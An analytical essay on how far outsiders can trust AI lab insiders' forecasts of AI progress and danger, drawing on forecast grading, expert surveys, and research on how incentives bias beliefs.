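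He didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all code everywhere, and a caption in its article dropped the "may" from his twelve-month forecast. On that reading, AI had a long way to go. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a trained program to detect AI-written Python functions in 80 million contributions to GitHub, a site where developers share code. By the end of 2024, AI was writing roughly 29–30% of the functions from US contributors, according to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026).

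After the six months, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated from industry surveys that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that went into production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but 40% is so far below 90% that the forecast was probably wrong.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* graded the forecast more generously by applying it only to Anthropic. Seven months after the interview, it estimated that AI was writing about half of the code that staff merged into shared projects. The estimate relied partly on private conversations with employees.

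| What "the code" means | AI's share in about September–October 2025 | Was the forecast right? |
|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | About 40%, on Claude's estimate | No |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50%, on Redwood Research's estimate | Probably not |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that staff ran once | Probably closer to 90% than 50%, but hard to measure | Perhaps |
| Merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% | Yes |

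Amodei told another interviewer that autumn that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When asked whether he meant 90% of all the company's code, he said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". Redwood Research was rightly more troubled by this claim than by the forecast itself. A track record is useful only if someone counts the misses, and a forecaster who counts his own has an interest in choosing whichever meaning of "the code" makes him right.

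The forecast looked better a few months later. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding product, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, Fortune (2026) reported. His claim calls for some caution, because another Anthropic employee had claimed 90% the previous autumn, and Redwood Research considers that earlier claim false. If Cherny was right, Anthropic passed 90% between seven and ten months after Amodei spoke. In that case, Amodei's confident forecast of three to six months was too early by a factor of about two, and his tentative forecast about twelve months was right for his own company.

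A miss of that size shouldn't count heavily against him. Redwood Research interprets his words as giving about a 65% chance that AI would reach 90% within six months, which leaves 35% for what happened. It guesses that its own forecast would have given that outcome a little over twice the probability. So the likelihood ratio favouring Redwood Research as the better forecaster is about 2, much weaker than the 6 for a single success in the invented example.

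This case also shows how exposure can mislead. Amodei knew more than almost anyone about how AI was changing programming at Anthropic. His forecast was most accurate there and least accurate for the rest of the industry, where he had no special knowledge.

### Scoring everyone else

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that AI had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace on quantitative measures, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on pace. The group graded itself, and the result depends partly on its choices. It preferred to average across categories because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, but counting every prediction equally gives 75%. One measure was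 either slightly ahead of pace or a third behind it, depending on whether it is compared with the group's model or with a graph on which the group had drawn the model's forecast incorrectly.

The table compares some of its predictions with other people's. SWE-bench Verified is a test made of real software problems.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | 9.7% average chance of four AI results | All four happened | Too slow |
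| Domain experts, same tournament | 2022 | 24.6% for the same results | All four happened | Too slow |
| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false, in Taylor's judgement | Too fast |
| Survey analysed by Epoch AI | About the start of 2025 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Same survey | About the start of 2025 | $16 billion revenue for three companies | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
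| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | $18 billion revenue for OpenAI | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |

Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, made one of the few short-range forecasts about danger. He expected AI to become capable in 2025 of causing an incident with hundreds of deaths or billions in damage. Taylor marks this as likely false because she found no strong sign that it had. But a capability can exist before anyone misuses it, so this grade is less certain than one for a forecast about test scores.

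The critic Gary Marcus did well on Taylor's list. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the hard tasks he and Brundage had agreed on, and none did. But predicting that something difficult won't happen within a year is usually safe. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that predicted no change beat the typical individual forecaster across all the subjects.

Predicting little change in AI has led to large errors. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The tournament's superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and its experts 8.6%. The same institute's 2026 panel seems to be repeating the mistake, because before its survey closed, a model had nearly reached the panel's median forecast for the end of 2026 on software tasks.

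Redwood Research's forecasts should be judged the same way as Amodei's. In late 2025, Redwood Research argued against Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027, mainly because the forecast required progress much faster than existing trends. METR's trend implied that AI would manage 3-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. A model reached 3.1 hours on METR's tests in spring 2026, more than half a year early. METR had updated its set of tasks in the meantime, so the comparison isn't exact, and Redwood Research could still be right about early 2027. But the trend it relied on seems to have underestimated progress by more months than Amodei overestimated it in his forecast about Anthropic's own code.

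AI experts did better than superforecasters on the AI questions in a 2022 forecasting tournament, but part of their advantage could be the ordinary optimism of specialists rather than better knowledge. In both AI and climate technology, experts expected more from the technology than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Experts also made larger errors in forecasting how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air.

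Very few of these comparisons are like for like. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament answered the same questions in the same year, but "experts" there doesn't mean lab staff. Epoch AI's comparison of people with earlier and later AGI dates is also fair, and it found no significant difference. The AI Futures Project's revenue forecast was closer than the survey's, but it covered one company instead of three and was made with a few more months of news. The most direct evidence about insiders is still Todd's comparison of company leaders with superforecasters.

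Total hit rates are also hard to compare. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A 48% hit rate would be remarkable for forecasts like Amodei's and poor for forecasts like Marcus's, so it means little unless we know how bold the forecasts were. Lists of individual predictions also depend on what someone chose to include. Most of the 2025 predictions that Taylor checked were too optimistic about AI, but she points out that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make predictions that others notice.

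Lab leaders could do a lot to improve the record. Apart from the prediction about code, Redwood Research knew of no Anthropic predictions about what should happen on the way to powerful AI in early 2027, and it has asked for forecasts 3 to 12 months ahead that anyone could check. Another test will come in 2030, when the 2022 tournament settles whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did, although both groups thought it very unlikely.

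## How do incentives change what a forecast tells us?

Ruth's shares can't explain what she expected as a student, but they might explain why she has since moved her forecast from 2030 to 2028, or why nothing she has seen at work has moved it back to 2035.

An incentive could affect Ruth's forecast in three ways. She might privately expect 2035 but tell people 2028. She might sincerely expect 2028, but only because she wants the shares to do well and is too easily impressed by good news. Or she might believe everything she says but keep quiet about her doubts, so her friends hear about the agent that finished a week's work but not about the training run that failed.

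Insiders' sincerity, which people often cite in their defense, does little to rule out wishful thinking. If an executive tells his own children the same thing, or an engineer holds on to shares she could have sold, that is good evidence that they aren't lying. But if Ruth's shares would have convinced her of 2028 even with AI advancing slowly, her sincere forecast is no better evidence than a lie. The subjects in Vavova's priming example were sincere too. An insider can also believe everything she says and still leave out facts that would have changed your mind.

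In one respect, sincere bias is harder to deal with than lying. A liar might reveal her honest estimate to a close friend, in a bet or under oath, but someone who has persuaded herself that a biased forecast is right has no other estimate to reveal.

### "Soon" and "not soon"

Take again the outsider who gives OpenAI's automated researcher a 20% chance of arriving by March 2028. Without incentives, an insider's "soon" has a likelihood ratio of 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2). Now suppose that a fraction q of insiders would say "soon" whatever the facts, and that the rest answer as before. The ratios become:

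ratio for "soon" = (q + 0.8 × (1 − q)) / (q + 0.2 × (1 − q))

ratio for "not soon" = (0.2 × (1 − q)) / (0.8 × (1 − q)) = 0.25

| Share who would say "soon" regardless | Ratio for "soon" | Her probability after "soon" | Ratio for "not soon" | Her probability after "not soon" | Chance that she hears "not soon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 50% | 0.25 | 6% | 68% |
| Half | 1.5 | 27% | 0.25 | 6% | 34% |
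| Nine in ten | 1.07 | 21% | 0.25 | 6% | 7% |

If nine in ten insiders would say "soon" regardless of the evidence, hearing it from one of them should raise an outsider's confidence in that forecast by only about one percentage point. The increase is the same whether those insiders are lying or have convinced themselves.

"Not soon" keeps its ratio of 0.25 because people who would say "soon" regardless of the facts never say "not soon", so anyone who does say it is responding to the facts. In this model, incentives make "not soon" rarer but leave it exactly as informative as it would be if nobody had any incentive. This is why a statement against interest, a claim that the speaker loses something by making, stays informative even when everything else an insider says has become nearly worthless.

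The outsider also learns about the speaker, because an insider who has said "not soon" about one milestone can't be one of those who always say "soon". If she then says "soon" about another milestone, the ratio for her report is 4, not 1.07. A shrewd insider could exploit this by making a concession that gives up very little, so outsiders should ask how much she really gave up.

That inference holds only if some insiders are more biased than others. If all were equally biased, and each one inclined to say "not soon" had a 50% chance of talking herself into "soon", the table's second row would be the same, with a 0.9 chance of "soon" if true and 0.6 if false. But an insider who admitted that one milestone was far off might still talk herself into "soon" on the next, so her candour about the first would be no reason to trust her more.

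The model also assumes that the incentive pushes only one way. Suppose half of insiders would say "soon" regardless of the facts, another tenth would say "not soon" regardless, and the remaining 40% respond to the facts. The ratio for "not soon" is then 0.18 divided by 0.42, or 0.43, which leaves an outsider who hears it at 10% instead of 6%. If 80% would always say "soon", 10% would always say "not soon" and only 10% respond to the facts, the ratio is 0.67. When few insiders report honestly, a few people with the opposite motive can therefore remove most of the evidential value of a statement against interest. Before giving a statement special weight, an outsider has to work out which way the speaker's motives push, and at an AI company they may well push both ways.

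### When the doubters keep quiet

The calculation is slightly different when some insiders stay silent. Suppose that no insider lies or deceives herself, but three-quarters of those who would have said "not soon" say nothing. Among the insiders who do speak, 94% say "soon" if it is true and 50% if it is false. The ratio for a "soon" from a randomly chosen speaker is then 1.9 instead of 4, even though every speaker is honest and unbiased.

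The outsider can learn more if she knows whom she asked, because she can then count refusals to answer as evidence. In this example, only people who would have said "not soon" keep quiet, so a refusal has the same ratio as "not soon", 0.25. In practice, staff also keep quiet because they have signed confidentiality agreements or dislike talking to strangers. If half of them would refuse whatever they thought, the ratio for a refusal rises to 0.72, which is still weak evidence.

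When a company stops publishing a measure of its progress that it used to release every quarter, outsiders can notice and ask why. But they have no way of knowing what it left out if it publishes whichever measure looks best at the time.

### Subtracting an exaggeration

Yes-or-no answers can make the damage from incentives look worse than it is, because everyone who gives in to them says the same thing. A forecast date can preserve more information. Suppose every insider takes three years off her honest estimate, so one who expects 2031 says 2028 and one who expects 2040 says 2037. An outsider who knows this can add the three years back and recover every honest estimate.

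Companies often rely on this kind of correction. Google advised staff to set quarterly targets they would meet about 65% of the time, according to *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013). People who know the convention can read "we will launch in September" as about a 65% chance of launching then. If they didn't know it, they would be too optimistic, even though nobody had tried to mislead them.

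The correction is less accurate when the outsider doesn't know how much a particular insider exaggerates. Suppose honest estimates typically miss by 4 years (one standard deviation), and insiders shorten theirs by 3 years on average, with a standard deviation of 3 years between insiders. An outsider who adds 3 years to a single insider's date still has a typical error of 5 years, the square root of 4² + 3². If she averages the corrected dates of 100 insiders whose errors are independent, the typical error falls to half a year.

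Asking more insiders doesn't help if they all exaggerate by the same unknown amount. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that all insiders give their true forecasts or that they all take 6 years off them. If she adds 3 years to their average forecast, she will still be off by about 3 years, whether she asks 100 insiders or 10,000.

If someone always exaggerates by the same amount, the exaggeration doesn't affect how much their forecast changes, even if nobody knows how large it is. So if Hassabis had been exaggerating by the same number of years all along, the change when he moved his AGI forecast earlier was as informative as the same change from someone with nothing to gain. If his reasons to exaggerate had grown in the meantime, they might explain some of the change.

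### Fifteen minutes on one side

These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to get because people usually choose their own incentives. Ruth expected rapid progress before she acquired shares whose value depends on it. If her forecasts differ from those of people who own no shares, the difference could come from the shares or from the views she already held. Researchers can separate the two effects by assigning incentives at random.

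Debating competitions routinely assign teams at random to argue for or against a motion. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments. In each round, the organisers announced the motion and each team's side, then gave the teams 15 minutes to prepare without doing any research. Just before the debate, the debaters estimated the probability that factual statements helpful to one side or the other were true. For example, one statement for a motion about free movement in the EU was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Accurate answers gave debaters a better chance of winning a cash prize.

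The two sides' probabilities differed by 7.2 percentage points on average, with each side leaning towards the facts that suited it. They also differed by 5.9 points on how likely the motion's supporters were to win most of the debates in the other rooms. Debaters were assigned to sides at random, so selection can't explain either gap.

Lying can't easily explain the gaps between opposing debaters' beliefs, since a debater who misreported her beliefs reduced her chance of a prize. At two of the tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues varied the prize. Raising it from €5 to €50 had no clear effect on the bias, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Hearing the other side for an hour didn't reliably close the gaps. More experienced debaters were less than half as biased about the facts as less experienced debaters, but about as biased about which side had the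 stronger case.

Debaters who happened to believe in the side they argued also got higher scores from the judges. If sincere advocates are more persuasive, an organisation that promotes its most persuasive people will end up with sincere spokespeople. Outsiders will then mostly meet people who pass any test of sincerity, whether or not what they say is true.

The bias was modest. If both sides moved equally far, debaters whose unbiased estimate would have been 50% gave about 54% to a claim that helped their side. An outsider who treats a forecast as worthless because the forecaster has an incentive is assuming a far larger effect. But the debaters had been on their side for only fifteen minutes, while staff at a lab may spend years on theirs. The debaters' whole task was also to persuade, so they are more like an executive presenting a company's plans than an engineer like Ruth, who spends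 her day on a codebase.

Schwardmann and colleagues also asked the judges at the online tournaments to predict the bias. The judges expected a gap of 10.5 points on the factual questions (the actual gap was 7.8) and 7.7 points on the other rooms' results (the actual gap was 7.2). People who know a setting well can apparently estimate the average bias closely enough to correct for it. But the judges were much worse at predicting which motions would produce the most bias, with correlations of about 0.4 between predicted and actual gaps. So a well-informed observer of the labs might know roughly how far insiders lean in general and still misjudge how far they lean on a particular question.

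### When the bias gets in

In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed bargaining experiments in which each side's idea of a fair outcome leaned towards its own interests. They concluded that this bias arises because people evaluate information selectively, and that it causes negotiations to break down.

In one of the experiments, from 1995, 94 people read the same papers about an invented trial and then tried to negotiate a settlement. Some learned which side they would represent before reading, and the others learned afterwards, so everyone had the same incentives by the time they negotiated. Opponents who had known their side while reading disagreed more about what would be fair and what the judge would award, even though they stood to gain from predicting the judge correctly. Schwardmann and colleagues report that the differences were 0.65 and 0.39 standard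 deviations in a 2019 replication.

So the incentive had most of its effect while people were taking in the evidence. If the same is true of Ruth, her shares give us more reason to doubt what she has concluded since 2023 than what she concluded as a student, when she had no stake in the answer. This is a problem for anyone who wants to defer to her, because the evidence she has seen since 2023 is the evidence outsiders lack.

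Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found a similar bias in real negotiations. These negotiators had careers and money at stake, so their situation is closer to that of people at an AI lab than an invented trial is. But they weren't randomly assigned to a side, and a person who thinks teachers deserve more pay is more likely to work for the union. The experiments show that the incentive can cause the bias, and the field study makes it more plausible that something similar happens outside experiments.

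None of these studies tested the effect of paying people to promote something, but Chen and Gesche (2017), described in Schwardmann and colleagues' review of earlier experiments, did. In that experiment, 99 people advised others on investments, and some were offered a commission for recommending a particular asset. When they later chose for themselves, those who had been offered the commission were 17 percentage points more likely to pick that asset. The commission no longer gave them a reason to prefer it, so they had apparently come to believe their own advice. The choice was small and artificial, but of all these experiments, this one is closest to Ruth's position, because she gains financially if others share her view.

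### Analysts and drug companies

Investment banks employ analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. The same banks earn fees as underwriters, helping companies sell their shares to the public. An analyst whose bank has just underwritten a company's shares has a reason to assess that company favorably.

*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack) found that shares recommended by underwriters' analysts did worse than shares that unaffiliated brokers rated as "buy", both before and after the recommendation. Investors corrected too little for the bias, even though they could easily have found out about the conflict of interest. *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) used figures on where the analysts' employers earned their revenue, and found that analysts with greater conflicts made more favourable recommendations.

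Neither comparison rules out selection, because a company preparing to sell shares may choose a bank whose analyst already admires it. Better inside knowledge could also make an affiliated analyst more favourable. *Conflict or Credibility* makes a version of this argument, claiming that analysts with conflicts credibly passed on good news that companies couldn't easily communicate in other ways. If that were the main effect, you would expect their picks to do at least as well as other brokers' picks, but Michaely and Womack found that they did worse.

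Like AI lab staff, stock analysts have both inside access and a financial interest. Researchers can detect bias in analysts' recommendations by tracking the share prices for a few months, but nobody can yet do the same for a forecast of AGI in 2030.

Medicine has much more data. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

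The mixture model shows roughly how much a ratio of 1.27 would reduce a study's value as evidence. Suppose half of all products work, and that an independent study reports success with probability 0.8 if the product works and 0.2 if it doesn't. Half of independent studies then report success. If 63.5% of sponsored studies do, and bias explains the whole difference, the results are what we would see if 27% of sponsored studies reported success whether or not the product worked. The likelihood ratio for a favourable report falls from 4 to about 2. A favourable sponsored study is still useful evidence, but it would take about two of them to equal one favourable independent study.

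Part of the difference may come from companies choosing to sponsor studies of products that are likely to work, rather than from bias. Cochrane nevertheless concluded that sponsorship itself leads to more favourable results, through biases that the standard checks on study quality don't detect. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of those checks, and better on blinding, which keeps people from knowing who is getting which treatment.

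Cochrane also found that sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their own results less often than other studies' conclusions did (a ratio of 0.83), so a reader can sometimes avoid part of the bias by skipping the conclusions and looking at the results. Much the same applies to a lab's announcements. A reader can set aside OpenAI's conclusion that it had built an automated research intern and look at the result it reported, a figure for how many tasks had needed human intervention.

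There is less evidence on whether companies withhold results. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies in selective outcome reporting, which is when researchers measure several things and report only some of them. But Cochrane was checking for omissions within published studies, so it couldn't count studies that companies never published. AI labs can withhold results even more freely than drug companies, because most of their internal tests never become studies.

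### Betting on your own project

Among these settings, Google is the most similar to an AI lab, and it now owns one. From 2005, it let staff bet artificial money on questions such as how many people would use Gmail or whether a project would finish on time. Staff exchanged their winnings for raffle tickets, with $10,000 in prizes each quarter. The price of a bet on an outcome showed how likely staff thought that outcome was.

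*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that in Google's prediction markets, prices for outcomes that would be good for the company were about 10 percentage points too high. In a later, fuller analysis, Cowgill and Zitzewitz traced the optimism to bets on whether projects would finish on schedule. They found no reliable optimism about demand for Google's products or their quality. Employees of Koch Industries, a materials company, bet on outside events such as commodity prices and showed almost no bias. The companies differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that people are most optimistic about things they are responsible for. If so, an OpenAI researcher's forecast of when OpenAI will have an automated researcher needs a bigger correction than her forecast of when anyone will.

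In Google's internal prediction markets, people who worked on a project, and their friends, were disproportionately likely to bet on its success. They may have done so to impress their managers, since the company displayed the market prices on its internal home page. They may also have believed in the project, since people who believe in a project are more likely to join it. Cowgill and Zitzewitz think that strategy, overconfidence and inexperience all contributed. New recruits were especially optimistic, perhaps because they hadn't yet learned that Google's targets were goals rather than forecasts.

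At least some of the optimism was sincere, because it rose and fell with Google's share price. On a day when the shares rose 2%, prices for good outcomes were 3 to 4 points higher than usual, and the effect disappeared within a couple of days. Someone who bets on her own project to please her boss has the same reason to do so when the shares fall. Selection can't explain the daily changes either, since Google's workforce barely changes from one day to the next.

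That still doesn't show that *owning* shares biases people. In *Stock Compensation and Employee Attention*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that Google employees' moods, working hours and decisions generally responded more strongly to the share price when the employees had larger grants of shares and options. This was true only of Google's own shares, not of the market as a whole, as you would expect if the grants were responsible. But Google didn't assign the grants at random, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz acknowledge that the employees who received more may already have been more sensitive to the share price.

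Google's optimism faded over the two and a half years of data. Experienced traders bet against it and profited, and people who kept losing tended to stop trading.

Google's staff could also be very blunt when they had a way to express their doubts. For six quarters, the company failed to meet its goal of hiring a senior executive to lead a new area. Employees had bet heavily against it meeting the goal. One of Google's senior executives told a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company", to laughter. Managers then changed their plans and filled the job that quarter.

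The best forecasters at Google were long-serving software engineers at headquarters, who knew the company well but usually had no stake in the project they were forecasting. They were less optimistic than other traders and made more money. Someone who wants to know whether OpenAI will have its automated researcher by March 2028 might therefore do better to ask an experienced engineer elsewhere in the company than the team building it.

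## Which way do motives push insiders and their critics?

In September 2026, the argument about insiders' motives shifted from how soon powerful AI would arrive to how dangerous it would be. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems act in line with human values, backed him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Dario Amodei then called for companies to pace frontier development, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported him.

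Many people concluded that the companies had ulterior motives. The investor Michael Burry, famous for predicting the American housing crash, called the push "self-serving". According to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*, he argues that a company that says its product might threaten humanity is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and that a slowdown would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from the Chinese and open-source developers who are catching up with them. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) calls the warnings "criti-hype", meaning self-criticism that works as promotion. He adds that people may suspect the companies of using talk of extinction to mask everyday harms such as copyright theft, bias and environmental damage.

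Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in October that all these stories are "clearly false". He argued that unaffiliated experts are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be incredibly dumb. These replies work well against the claim that the companies are running a plot, but less well against the claim that people's interests have biased their sincere beliefs.

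### Researchers with nothing to sell

Alexander's main evidence about unaffiliated experts is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the fourth in a series of surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and that the average was 18%. Fifty-one percent of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and about a quarter gave at least 25%.

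The dates support Alexander, since what the companies said in autumn 2026 can't have influenced the answers researchers gave in December 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, run in 2016, when OpenAI was new and Anthropic didn't exist. The median respondent already gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The median was still 5% in 2023 and then doubled in a year. Researchers may have reacted to better AI or to the companies' warnings, so the latest figure is less independent of the labs than the first.

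AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people, and only about 10% replied. Even if everyone who didn't reply thinks the risk is below 10%, about 760 respondents still put it at 10% or more, though they would make up only 4% of those invited. So the low response rate matters a great deal for estimating what the average AI researcher believes, but much less for establishing whether anyone without a lab salary shares the worry. For the 2023 survey, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is somewhat reassuring, but we still don't know how worried the people who didn't reply were.

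The survey doesn't establish Alexander's claim that outsiders are *just as* concerned as insiders. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably under-represents lab staff, because their companies publish less than they used to. The reported figures also don't show lab staff separately. The best-known figures for insiders come from people who chose to speak. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with twelve current and former lab employees. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that members of safety teams are over-represented. Ordinary engineers at the labs could easily be less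 worried than academics. In Field's 2025 survey, people in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to think that others overstate catastrophic risks.

Hubinger's figure also has a deadline, while the survey's question was about future AI in general. The median respondent didn't expect machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people until 2042. A respondent who answered 10% hasn't agreed with Hubinger that there is a 10% chance of extinction by 2036.

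Some researchers object to surveys asking about extinction. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in an earlier one. He told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without saying how it would happen, and that such talk is a smokescreen for more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, answered that at least one survey should find out whether researchers are worried about extinction. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could name any concern. Both results can be right, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and worry mostly about something else. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information,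 compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

Alexander guesses that researchers would be more worried today. The newest figures, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, come from an October 2026 poll of 103 published AI researchers by the website Cybernews. About 30% thought it highly plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33% thought it somewhat plausible, and 8% ruled it out. Almost half expected AI's long-term effect to be good. The questions differ too much from AI Impacts' to show a trend, and the poll came right after a month of headlines about Coxon.

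In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. But the examples of a catastrophe included a loss of more than $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause. The survey is therefore good evidence that concern about AI extends well beyond the labs, but it provides almost no evidence about how likely extinction is.

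The people Alexander names are less detached than the survey respondents. Geoffrey Hinton worked for Google until the year he began warning the public. Kokotajlo, Coxon and Paul Christiano all worked at labs, and Christiano now sits on OpenAI's board, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes. To show how small this world is, the same article points out that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and has issued equally alarming warnings. When a board member, an evaluator and the head of a non-profit all say they are frightened, their opinions may not be independent.

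Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and never worked for a major AI company, is the best example on Alexander's list of a competent person who came to fear AI without a lab paying him. The survey is further evidence that this can happen, but it can't show that lab staff would still be worried if the labs stopped paying them.

### Worried before they had companies

Alexander's list of early statements includes the report of Amodei debating superintelligence in 2013 and Altman's warning of February 2015. Alexander also lists Musk, who said in 2014, before he had any AI business, that "we are summoning the demon", and then agreed to give $10 million to AI safety work.

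A belief that someone held before taking a job can't have come from the job, but the job can still keep the belief in place. Suppose a doctor recommended a drug for years before its maker hired her. If a large trial now goes badly and she keeps recommending the drug, her salary may well be the reason, and her earlier recommendations don't show whether it is. To test whether Amodei's job keeps his belief in place, you would want to know how he responded to evidence that AI was safer than he had thought, which a statement from 2013 doesn't show.

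Early statements don't remove the selection effect either. People who already feared AI founded Anthropic, so an outsider who learns that its leaders are afraid learns mostly what kind of person starts such a company.

Alexander's history is more useful on the narrower question of why these people want a slowdown. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped companies would cooperate. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who outlined a coalition of labs that would work with an international body. Amodei therefore wanted something close to his 2026 proposal about four years before Anthropic existed. Burry's explanation would look good if Amodei had first thought of coordination between labs when Anthropic had a lead to protect.

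Altman's early statement is more open to criticism. In 2015 he wanted regulation that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and ten months later he started OpenAI. Alexander quotes this as evidence that Altman was already worried, and it is. But a critic could reply that Altman also already wanted rules that favoured some developers over others, and soon became a developer himself.

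### Would the plan be stupid?

The newsletter Big Technology makes a business case against the theory that researchers' warnings about AI are marketing. AI is already unpopular in the US, and politicians have used the warnings to call for hearings and pauses. The companies need to grow quickly to justify their valuations and sell shares to the public. Big Technology concludes that if the warnings are marketing, they are "a massive failure".

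That argument is convincing if the aim is to sell subscriptions, but less so if the aim is to hold off competitors, because a company that loses revenue to a slowdown can still come out ahead of rivals that lose more. Alvaro Bedoya, a former official at the Federal Trade Commission, has argued that antitrust law shouldn't let large AI companies coordinate in ways that keep cheaper competitors out, and he can be right even if the warnings are entirely true.

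A bias doesn't have to benefit the person who has it. The debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' experiment reduced their chances of winning a prize by believing what suited their side. If a strategy would be foolish, that is good evidence that nobody deliberately chose it, but people often talk themselves into things that cost them money.

A sincere executive and a scheming one would both ask for regulation, so an outsider can infer very little from the request alone. She could learn more from the details, because a schemer would prefer rules that hurt his rivals more than they hurt him. Amodei's proposal provides mixed evidence. Letting independent evaluators into the labs mostly burdens the company that lets them in, while coordination between companies could shut others out. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, but for now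 such access is at the company's discretion. Critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. A commitment that Anthropic can withdraw constrains the company less than a law would, so it is weaker evidence of good faith.

### Dangerous is a different claim from soon

A company raising money gains if investors think AI will soon do a great deal of paid work, but it is much less clear that it gains if they think AI will kill them. So an outsider with good reason to discount the labs' forecasts of rapid progress shouldn't automatically discount their warnings of danger by the same amount.

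The limited evidence suggests that researchers' views about the speed of AI progress vary with their employer more than their views about its danger do. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers at frontier labs and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers about explosive growth. Incentives would produce that split, and so would exposure, since lab staff see more of what AI can do. On either explanation, the fear isn't limited to lab employees. One of the interviewees' most frequent concerns was that AI-driven progress would accelerate behind closed doors, which a lab would have little reason to publicise.

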